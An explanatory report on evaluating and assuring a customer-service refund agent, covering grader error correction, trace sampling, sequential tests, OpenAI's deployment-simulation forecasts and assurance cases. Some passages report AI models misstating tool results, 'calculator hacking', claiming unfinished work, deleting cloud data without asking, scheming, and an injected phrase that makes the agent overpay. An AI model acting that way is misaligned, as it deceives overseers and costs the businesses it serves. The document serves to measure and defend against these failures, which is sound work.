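Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models as graders:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and it flags 3% of the refund agent's runs, the estimated breach rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. Of 50,000 runs, about 640 would be breaches. The grader would catch about 510 of them and miss about 130. It would also flag about 990 compliant runs, so most of its flags would be false.

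The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 0.97, false flags alone would account for the whole 3% and the estimated breach rate would be zero. At 0.99, the estimate would be 2.5%. The retailer has to measure the specificity by having people label some runs, and the resulting uncertainty is often larger than any other in the calculation. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate, which in the refund agent's terms is:

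[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *f* is the flagged rate over *n* runs, *t* is the corrected rate, and *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled *m*₀ compliant runs and *m*₁ breaches. When breaches are rare, the middle term dominates.

Suppose staff label 200 compliant runs, of which the grader passes 196, and 100 breaches, of which it flags 80. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval for the breach rate, which includes a small-sample adjustment, then runs from 0 to 3.4%. The retailer could have anywhere from 0 to 1,700 breaches a month, even though the grader checked every run. Labelling more breaches would hardly narrow the interval, but with 2,000 labelled compliant runs and the same error rates, it would run from 0.4% to 2.1%, or roughly 210 to 1,030 breaches a month.

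The correction can produce impossible values when there are very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a grader whose specificity on one dataset was estimated from three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

A grader's error rates can also change with the model it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on exam questions. In biology, one grader's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for the other's. A sum of 1 is no better than guessing. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the less accurate one appear better, with high apparent confidence. After a model upgrade, the retailer should therefore have people label new runs before it concludes that the new version breaks policy less often.

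All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, and the correction can't fix them if they're wrong. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong expected answers.

### Choosing which live runs to review

The simplest way to estimate an overall failure rate is to review a random sample, in which every trace has the same chance of selection. If reviewers read 500 of the month's 50,000 traces and find five failures, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of traces reviewed and hardly at all on how many the agent produced, so a retailer with a tenth of the traffic would need almost as many reviews for the same precision.

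A random sample may contain few of the runs that matter most. In stratified sampling, the retailer divides the traces into groups and samples each one separately. Suppose 5% of runs involve refunds above $150. Reviewers read 300 traces from that group and find 30 failures (10%), then read 300 of the rest and find three (1%). The overall rate weights each group by its share of live runs:

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%

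The estimate is 725 failures a month. Dividing the 33 failures by the 600 traces would overstate the rate at 5.5%, or 2,750 failures a month, because large refunds are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

Risk-based sampling makes suspicious runs more likely to be reviewed. It can still produce an overall rate if every run has some known chance of selection and the retailer weights each reviewed run by one divided by that chance. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed choose outputs for expert review in roughly this way.

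The random part is essential. Suppose reviewers read only the 1,500 runs that the grader flagged and confirm 513 breaches. The month had about 640 breaches if the grader catches 80% of them, but 5,130 if it catches 10%. The reviewers couldn't tell which was true, because the missed breaches are all among the 48,500 runs that nobody read.

Also reviewing a random 500 of those unflagged runs would settle much of the question. If one were a breach, the estimate would be about 97 breaches in the unflagged group and about 610 for the month. The interval for the missed breaches would still be wide, from about 2 to 540, but it would rule out the 4,600 that the poor grader would have missed.

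### Checking the total every day

The intervals so far assume that the retailer decides in advance how many runs to review and looks at the result once. In live use, someone will probably check the running total every morning and act when it looks bad.

A standard test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the retailer checks the data once. If the retailer checks a growing total ten times, at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. This is lower than for ten separate samples, because each total includes the earlier data, but it rises with every check and approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

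Some sequential tests stay valid no matter when the retailer stops. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the agent is good enough. Suppose the claim is that at most 1% of runs fail, and the retailer worries that the rate may be 2%. The retailer starts with a score of 1. After reviewing each randomly chosen run, it multiplies the score by 0.02/0.01 = 2 if the run failed, or by 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99 if it succeeded.

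If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the bet loses money on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and places only fair or losing bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The retailer can therefore check the score after every run and raise the alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test.

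This freedom makes the sequential test somewhat less sensitive than a one-time test. After 300 reviewed runs, nine failures would bring the score to about 27 and raise the alarm, while eight would leave it at about 13, which is too low. A one-time test planned for 300 runs would raise the alarm at seven failures. If the true failure rate were 2%, the sequential test would need roughly 800 reviewed runs on average to raise the alarm.

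### Auditing as statistical monitoring

In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose to organise all auditing around calculations like these, treating it as a problem of "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". The auditor writes each desired property as a measurable constraint, keeps estimating the risk that the live system violates it, and intervenes when the risk passes a threshold. The methods they cite include sequential tests that stay valid whenever the auditor stops collecting data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) had already described an AI audit as a hypothesis test, and the newer proposal extends the idea to continuous monitoring.

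The proposal is a position paper and reports no experiment on an agent, but the refund agent suggests where it would work. The proposal suits the requirement that at most 1% of refunds be for the wrong amount, because reviewers can check an amount against the order and the retailer can combine a random sample with a sequential test. It isn't needed for the rule that a person must approve every refund above $200. If the records are complete, the retailer can match every refund above $200 to an approval and count the exceptions, which is better than estimating them.

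The proposal is hardest to apply to a constraint such as treating customers fairly, because the retailer must first decide what fairness means. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge this, citing COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rates differed by race, while its developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, so better statistics could not have settled the dispute.

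Their worked example uses conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's output into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Vadlamani and colleagues present it as a way to audit fairness after deployment, when data may no longer be independent and identically distributed. But the method still requires the audit data to be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their statistical properties. Data from live agents often doesn't meet this condition. If the retailer calibrates in October and audits during the January returns season, for example, the data probably won't be exchangeable.

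Vadlamani and colleagues count an audit as a success if developers use its findings to produce a model that passes. That standard would let developers keep testing new versions until one passes by chance. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300 runs without a failure. If engineers make 14 prompt edits that don't change the failure rate, and test each version on 300 new complaints, there is about a 50% chance that at least one version passes. An auditor would need to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

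### Dependent runs, changing configurations and adversaries

Failures of live agents often come in clusters. If a payment system fault made 30% of one day's runs fail, it would add about 500 failures to the month, as many as a steady failure rate of 1% would cause. A sample of 3,000 traces from other days could contain no failures, and the rule of three would then wrongly put the upper bound on the monthly failure rate at 0.1%. Spreading the sample over the whole month helps, but the usual interval would still be too narrow if reviewers chose a few days and read many traces from each. Clustering also affects the sequential test, whose guarantee requires the chance of failure on every run, given the earlier runs, to be at most 1%. An outage can therefore set off the alarm even when the monthly average is within the limit. The retailer might find that alarm useful, but it would not be evidence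 about the average.

Changing an agent's configuration leaves less evidence about the version in use. If 200 of the 300 clean runs came before a model upgrade, only 100 tested the current agent, and the bound rises from 1% to 3%. Engineers may have good reasons to think that a small prompt edit didn't change the agent's behaviour, but the earlier runs can't establish that. A random sample of the month's traces still estimates the average rate across all the versions that ran. However, an average of 1% could mean 0.5% for the first three weeks and 2.5% for the version released in the fourth, which will handle next month's complaints.

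Adversaries are the worst case, because they choose the agent's inputs. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their definition of reliability. Suppose one honest complaint in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the refund agent pay $200 the retailer doesn't owe. A random sample of 300 complaints would have only a 3% chance of including the phrase, and its accidental use would cost the retailer about $1,000 a month. But a fraudster who discovered the phrase could put it in every message. The losses would then depend on how many claims the fraudster could file before somebody noticed, even though the failure rate among honest customers hadn't changed.

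## Can tests built from production data predict behaviour better?

The refund agent's past runs contain much of what invented tests lack, including customers' own wording and the real mix of claims. Before the retailer changes the agent's model, it can replay those runs with the new version and see what it does differently. OpenAI has tried this on a large scale with ChatGPT conversations. Its forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming nothing would change. Evidence about agents is scarcer because a replay must also imitate the systems they act on.

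### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI published its method in June 2026 under the name Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
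3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Freeze the grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers freeze the graders so that changes in measurement can't cause a gap between forecast and outcome. They regenerate only one reply per conversation because simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. A replay therefore shows how the new model responds to a user, but not how the user would then reply.

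The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine others, such as misstating what a tool returned. They forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they revised the forecasts after release but froze them before looking at the real rates.

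### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's established method tests models on "challenging prompts", real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Those prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), while the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Across the 20 tracked behaviours, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

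Much of the simulation's lead over the challenging prompts comes from extremist content. The challenging prompts drew none from any of the models, so they could not predict a direction of change, and Williams and colleagues counted a miss for each of the three releases. Without this category, the simulation would score nine out of ten on large changes and the challenging prompts seven. The misses still reflect a real weakness, because a test that every model passes cannot show how the models differ. The simulation did detect the changes in extremist content, even though such content appeared in fewer than five of every 100,000 replies.

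The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours in three releases), predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The real rates ranged from about one to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, so the correlation mainly means the method can tell common failures from rare ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7.

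Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
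| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour no better than assuming it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, and the preregistered test found no evidence of an improvement (*p* = 0.66). The scoring rule gives common behaviours more weight, so the success on tool results almost exactly cancelled the failure on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

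The simulation had a smaller error than the previous rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because choosing those behaviours guarantees that the previous rate was wrong by at least that much, and nobody can identify them before release. The simulation was also more accurate than rates estimated from challenging prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

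In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. The researchers know of no other new kind of misalignment in this traffic, so the evidence that such audits can find unknown failures comes from one retrospective test. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would show the behaviour was 21 times too low, and GPT-5.2's rate would have been a better guess.

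To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced its live rates. The largest errors appeared because the replayed rates differed from the live ones. They estimate that with a perfect replay environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the cause was a difference between the replay software and the live service, which they have since fixed. Changes in what users asked about mattered less, although rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, but note that updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

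OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's rates in replay differed from its live rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures do not measure the accuracy of forecasts made before release. OpenAI had published such forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed the simulation too much to check them fairly. In *GPT-5.6*, a blog review of the card, thezvi welcomes the shift towards real traffic but complains that changes of method make many measurements incompatible with those in earlier cards.

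Replayed conversations looked much less like tests than conventional tests did. GPT-5.2, asked to classify finished transcripts, labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional tests. Reasoning about grading or oversight appeared in 0.12% of real replies, 0.08% of replayed ones and between 0.8% and 76% of those from conventional tests. However, the comparison left out OpenAI's challenging prompts, which also come from real conversations, so replayed conversations may look no less like tests than those prompts do.

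OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Stratified sampling that favours risky conversations could help, but it would still miss failures that depend on new abilities the old conversations didn't require.

### Replaying an agent's tool calls

The main study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, conversations with file attachments, and the programming interface (API) through which other companies' software uses the models. The refund agent would probably reach its model through the API, so the retailer can't assume that its own forecasts would be off by a factor of about 1.5. But it can infer that replay must use the same harness and settings as the live service. If mismatched software caused the worst errors in a chatbot, it could easily make forecasts even less accurate for an agent that depends on order records and a payment system.

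Williams and colleagues did try the method on coding agents in a separate experiment. They took about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own employees, for which they had the complete state of the code, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn in place of GPT-5.4. A run can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model make them for real could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Another language model therefore imitated the tools, with four aids. The retailer could build an equivalent of each:

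| Aid given to the tool simulator | Purpose | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Repeats the recorded result when the new model makes the same call, including any failure | The trace of the original complaint |
| The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container | Runs commands that need no outside system | A copy of the order database and refund policy from that day |
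| A database of past tool calls and responses | Shows what a typical response looks like | Past responses from the payment system, including timeouts |
| Read-only access to network services | Shows what a live lookup would probably return | Order lookup without the power to change anything |

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same run and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also improved realism on its own.

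A simulated tool response can be realistic and still be wrong, as when a mock payment tool confirms a payment that would have timed out on the live system. How often simulated runs pass as real may also depend on the judge and the model under test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 picked the real run 52.5% of the time, so simulated runs passed as real 47.5% of the time. That figure fell to 42% when GPT-5.6 Sol was both the judge and the model under test.

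Some evidence suggests that the simulated rates are accurate too. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding runs, its rates of misaligned behaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. A simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more serious overreach, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than GPT-5.5's, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's newest model, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. All these results concern programmers inside one company, and OpenAI cautions in the two earlier cards that such results don't directly measure safety in outside use.

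### Public conversations for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator usually can't see a provider's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to share their chats. Five OpenAI models each wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and a grader checked the replies for 19 behaviours.

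The old conversations were still useful for forecasting. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of three of the models, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. These WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders generally can't read a model's raw reasoning either, but hiding it from the grader raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Their forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most.

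WildChat was much worse for predicting the six behaviours most closely linked to agents, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors for these at about 37 times those for the other behaviours. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times across eight misaligned behaviours, which include these six. It is plausible that WildChat predicts agent-related behaviours less well, because it consists mostly of short chats without tools, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

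Public data also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings almost matched. An OpenAI model did the grading and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Using a second grader barely changed the order, but that grader was also an OpenAI model.

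An auditor could use such a ranking to question the retailer's choice of model. It would be of little use for checking the refund agent's payments, because WildChat contains no orders to look up and no refunds to issue. The auditor needs the retailer's own traces to check those payments.

### Testing a new version of the refund agent

Suppose the retailer wants to move the agent to a new model. It draws 20,000 of last month's traces at random, cuts each one at a customer's message, and lets the new version continue from there with payments and email disabled. If the new version looks up the same order, it gets the recorded result, and the tool simulator supplies the result of any call that the old version never made. But if the new version asks the customer for a photograph that the old version didn't request, the trace contains no reply. The retailer must then stop the run or simulate the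 customer, with the distortions that simulated customers introduce.

The retailer should replay the old version as well. Suppose 1.0% of the old version's live refunds were for the wrong amount, but only 0.6% are wrong in replay. If the new version gets 0.9% wrong in replay, its error rate there is 50% higher than the old version's. Assuming replay misses the same share of both versions' failures, the live rate would rise to about 1.5%, or 750 wrong refunds a month instead of 500. Comparing the new version's 0.9% in replay with the old version's 1.0% in live use would wrongly suggest an improvement. OpenAI now compares one simulation with another for this reason.

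Small replays can't reliably detect a difference like this. With 2,000 traces, the retailer would expect 12 failures from the old version and 18 from the new one, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 20,000, it would expect 120 and 180, which is hard to explain by chance.

**Shadow running** tests the new version on today's messages instead of last month's complaints. The old version keeps serving customers. The new one receives the same messages and looks up the same live records, but the harness discards any refunds or emails it issues. This removes the risk that old traces no longer match current traffic. It can't show how customers would react to the new version, because they see only the old version's replies. It also doesn't test whether the new version can handle a payment system failure.

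Reviewers can save time by reading only the runs in which the two versions propose different actions. If the versions differ in 300 of 10,000 runs, and the new one is right in 180 of those and the old one in 90, the new version would make 90 fewer mistakes per 10,000 runs, or 450 fewer a month. This review doesn't measure the overall failure rate, because both versions may make the same mistake in the runs that nobody reads.

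**A limited release** lets the new version act for a small, randomly chosen share of customers. The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each run, to a version, so that someone who returns with a second complaint gets the same one. It should also compare the two versions over the same days, so that a payment outage or a rush of January returns affects both. If it compared the new version with last month's results instead, it would wrongly attribute the effects of such events to the new version.

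With 5% of traffic, the new version would handle 2,500 runs in a month. If the old version fails 1% of the time and the new one 2%, the retailer would expect 50 failures rather than 25, which is enough to notice. The retailer would probably miss an increase to 1.2%, which would add only five failures. Mistakes in a limited release also affect real customers, so the retailer should first limit the possible losses. At one refund per run, cutting the usual $200 refund limit to $50 would reduce the most the new version could pay out in the month from $500,000 to $125,000. Fraudsters may take longer than a month to find its weaknesses, especially if they rarely encounter it.

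### Making repeated tests cheaper

Running a large test after every prompt edit is slow and expensive. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied this problem in a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers repeatedly ran a 519-question test that took about three hours. She and Lin took 574 of these runs from a 52-day period, using the first half to analyse the questions and the second half to check how well part of the test could predict the full score.

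Their most accurate method borrows from the adaptive exams that some schools and licensing bodies give. In its simplest form, it assigns each version of the agent an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and estimates:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

When ability equals difficulty, the agent's chance of success is 50%, and when ability is two units higher, it is 88%. The program always selects the question with a chance closest to 50%, because its outcome is the hardest to predict, and then updates its estimate of the agent's ability. At the end, it fills in the expected results of the questions it left out. The best-performing version gives the agent several abilities instead of one. With 200 questions (38.5% of the test), its estimate of the full score was off by 1.03 percentage points on average, compared with 1.79 for 200 questions chosen at random.

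The developers chose a simpler method for everyday use. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each group. With 200 questions, the average error was about 1.4 points. Every version of the agent answered the same questions, so the developers could see which ones a change had caused it to get wrong. The selection also worked for five other families of agent, with an error of about 1.5 points. Reusing old results for questions whose outcome rarely changed was less accurate, with an error of more than four points at a similar saving.

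Although the title suggests production data, analysts wrote the questions. She and Lin measured error against the full test rather than against how the agent performed for its users. The study shows that a short test can stand in for a long one, but if the long test mispredicts live behaviour, the short one will too. With an average error of one point, their methods can also miss a one-point decline, and She and Lin did not measure how often this would happen. The retailer could run 200 of its replay cases after each small edit and all of them before a release. She and Lin recommend choosing the subset again after any material change to the model, prompts or tools.

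### Privacy limits and agents with no history

Customers wrote their messages to get a refund, not to help test software, and replaying them may send their details to a new model provider. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to improve its models with their data, and automatically removed identifying details before the tests. Both precautions can affect the results. Users who opt out may ask for different things, and missing details can change how a model behaves or how a grader judges it. OpenAI suspected that removing details had led graders to report fabricated facts where there were none. If the retailer replaces order numbers in its traces, it should replace them the same way in its copy of the database. Otherwise the lookups will fail, and the agent may appear to invent orders.

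An agent that has never run has no traces to replay, and an agent given a new power has no traces of using it. If the retailer now let the refund agent offer store credit, last month's traces would not show customers bargaining over it. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that their results don't show that the method can cope with a sudden change in a model's capabilities. For a first release, the retailer could replay complaints that staff handled before it had an agent, then run the agent in shadow mode alongside staff. Next, the agent could draft each refund for a member of staff to approve or correct. Each reviewed draft would give the retailer a trace for testing the next version.

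## What evidence should be gathered at each stage, and how does it support a claim?

Replays, limited releases and reviewed samples all produce numbers about the refund agent. Before relying on one of these numbers, a manager needs to know which claim it supports, which configuration it describes and when it stops applying. The retailer has to plan early to have this information. For example, Ge and colleagues point out that judging a repair depends on the requirements the agent is meant to meet.

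### Evidence from design to retirement

The table lists what the retailer should collect. A small company might give several of these jobs to one person, but the person who built the agent shouldn't approve its release.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Owner | What makes it expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | What may the agent do, and what could go wrong? | Intended use, hazard analysis, a reason for each permission | Head of customer service | A new task or permission |
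| Testing | Does this configuration follow the refund policy? | Test results, including failed versions and the grader's error rates | Engineering team | A change to the configuration, the policy or the mix of complaints |
| Release | Who accepted the remaining risk, and why? | Signed approval naming the configuration, its known failures and the conditions for withdrawal | A named manager outside engineering | The approval's end date, or a breach of its conditions |
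| Operation | Does the agent still behave as approved? | Monitoring results, reviewed samples, payment checks, incident records | Operations team | Time, as customers and fraudsters change |
| Change | Which earlier evidence still applies? | Description of the change, comparison of versions, new approval | Release manager | The next change |
| Retirement | Can the agent still act? | Proof that its credentials no longer work, list of unfinished refunds | IT security team | Anyone restoring its access |

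A hazard analysis lists the ways the agent could cause harm and what prevents each one. It also connects evidence from different stages. Suppose it includes the risk of paying a refund twice after a timeout. The designers make the refund tool reject a second refund for the same order, testers make the mock payment system time out, and the operations team counts duplicate payments. If a duplicate still gets through, an auditor can check which of these measures failed.

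Limiting an agent's permissions can make some tests unnecessary. The retailer's agent has to read orders, but it doesn't have to change customers' bank details. If the retailer withholds permission to change them, nobody needs to test whether the agent would misuse it. At retirement, an administrator should try the agent's old credentials and record that every system rejects them, because a closed ticket marked "access removed" shows only that somebody reported removing it.

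Some recent proposals build such checks into routine operations. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) starts with a map of everything an agent depends on, then repeats its checks on a schedule and after relevant changes. It aims to catch operational failures before users rely on bad output and doesn't try to prove that the agent is correct. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) requires evaluation evidence before any agent changes status, including retirement. One problem it addresses is agents that stay in use months after their last evaluation.

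A fixed expiry date is a crude safeguard because recent evidence can be wrong and old evidence can still be valid. Mirto and colleagues therefore want evidence to have explicit expiry conditions that specify which changes invalidate the claim the evidence supports, which warning signs count, and how much testing must follow.

### How an assurance case works

An assurance case sets out why a body of evidence should convince someone of a claim. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the idea to British safety rules that followed the Windscale nuclear accident in the late 1950s. Railway and car standards now require assurance cases about safety, known as safety cases (Hobbs, 2015, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*).

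Suppose the retailer claims that the refund agent can't pay a customer more than $200 without approval. Its evidence is that the refund tool blocked all 500 unapproved payments that testers attempted. The argument is that the same code handles every refund, so it will block live attempts too. The argument assumes that the agent has no other way to pay customers. If an engineer discovers that the agent can also issue store credit, the claim fails, even though every test result was correct. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, calls such a reason for doubt a defeater and makes a documented search for defeaters part of the case.

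### A worked case for the refund agent

The retailer now wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds breach policy. It must first specify which refunds the claim covers and what counts as a breach. Suppose the claim covers every refund the current configuration issues over the next three months. A refund is a breach if the written policy forbids it, if the amount is wrong, or if the agent skipped a required check or approval. If each of the 50,000 monthly runs issues one refund, the claim allows fewer than 50 breaches a month.

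This definition leaves out some important failures. An agent that refused every valid complaint would satisfy the claim, because it would issue no refunds. Refunding a fraudster's false complaint isn't a breach if the agent made every check the policy requires. The retailer needs separate claims for these failures.

| Kind of breach | Evidence | What it supports | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
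| Over $200 without approval | The tool blocks it, and staff match payments to approvals | No such breaches | Another way to pay customers |
| Two refunds for one order | The tool blocks the second | No such breaches | One order recorded under two numbers |
| Forbidden refund, wrong amount or skipped check | 3,000 randomly chosen live refunds with no breach | Fewer than about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence | Breaches that reviewers missed |
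| Breach caused by an attacker | Testers try to trick the agent | The agent resists the attacks they tried | A new attack |

Access limits give a claim the firmest support, but only for rules the tool can check. Auditing the agent's judgement about whether a customer qualifies for a refund requires a sample of live decisions. Reviewing 3,000 refunds at two minutes each would take 100 hours. A plan that allows one breach needs about 4,700 reviews.

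If a test on 3,000 replayed complaints found no errors, it would justify a limited release. The test could also include situations too rare for a live sample, such as an unusual payment fault, but it couldn't establish the error rate in live use. A limited release with 5% of traffic would take about five weeks to produce 3,000 refunds, even if staff reviewed every one, so the manager who approves the first release must accept a weaker claim.

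Parts of the case would still be unsupported. If reviewers miss a fifth of breaches, the bound rises to 1.25 in 1,000, which is too high. The sample also covers only past refunds, so the claim about the next three months assumes that customers and payment systems won't change much. The retailer also can't use a sample of honest customers to estimate what a new attack could do. It can defend the claim for ordinary use of this configuration, but not for an agent under attack.

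*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a more ambitious case, about a fictional robotics company that wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for its robots. The main claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means losses above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

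The team's overall target was 1 in 10,000. They allowed half of that, 1 in 20,000, for harm involving human malice, and split the rest equally between the agent's mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues a goal the company doesn't share. These allowances add up correctly only if each possible accident belongs to exactly one category, and the team hadn't tested that on mixed cases. They also list as an unresolved doubt that they had no derivation for the overall target. Nobody had gathered evidence for the new controls, so all these figures are targets.

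Barrett and colleagues had hoped to reuse a safety case about scheming that Google DeepMind had published for its own use of the model, but that case depended on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also set a much higher threshold for severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to be over $1 billion. They recommend that AI developers supply models with explicit conditions of use, as makers of railway and car components do. Until then, the retailer has to make its own case for the refund agent, whatever the model's developer has published.

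### Combining evidence of different strengths

Two pieces of evidence can support a claim much less than they appear to if the same mistake affects both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering shared causes of failure and where each piece is valid. Suppose automated checks and staff reviews each miss 10% of breaches. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of breaches. But if both rely on a staff guide that gives the wrong deadline for returns, they could miss the same 10%.

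The retailer can add upper bounds on different kinds of breach without assuming independence, as long as it also adds the chances that each bound is wrong. If it is 97.5% confident that wrong amounts affect at most 0.05% of refunds, and equally confident about ineligible refunds, it can be 95% confident that the two together affect at most 0.1%. Each bound requires about 7,400 clean reviews. If the retailer instead checks every sampled refund for both problems and calculates a single bound, it needs only about 3,000 clean reviews to support the same combined claim.

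Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, turns such rules into a ledger. Each entry ties a piece of evidence to a deployment, defined by its model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, including its users. The entry also records what the checking method could see, its assumptions and where its data came from. A requirement can have one of three standards of proof:

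| Standard | What it requires | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The requirement holds in every run, under stated assumptions | The tool blocks every unapproved refund above $200 |
| Suite | The requirement applied often enough in a named set of tests, and no run broke it | No wrong amounts in 500 test complaints |
| Risk | The violation rate is below a limit, with stated confidence, for a named distribution of runs | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds in October breached policy |

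Test suite results can't show that an agent meets a risk requirement unless there is also evidence that the tests represent live use. Evidence about one deployment can't support a claim about another either, because changing any component may change what the agent does.

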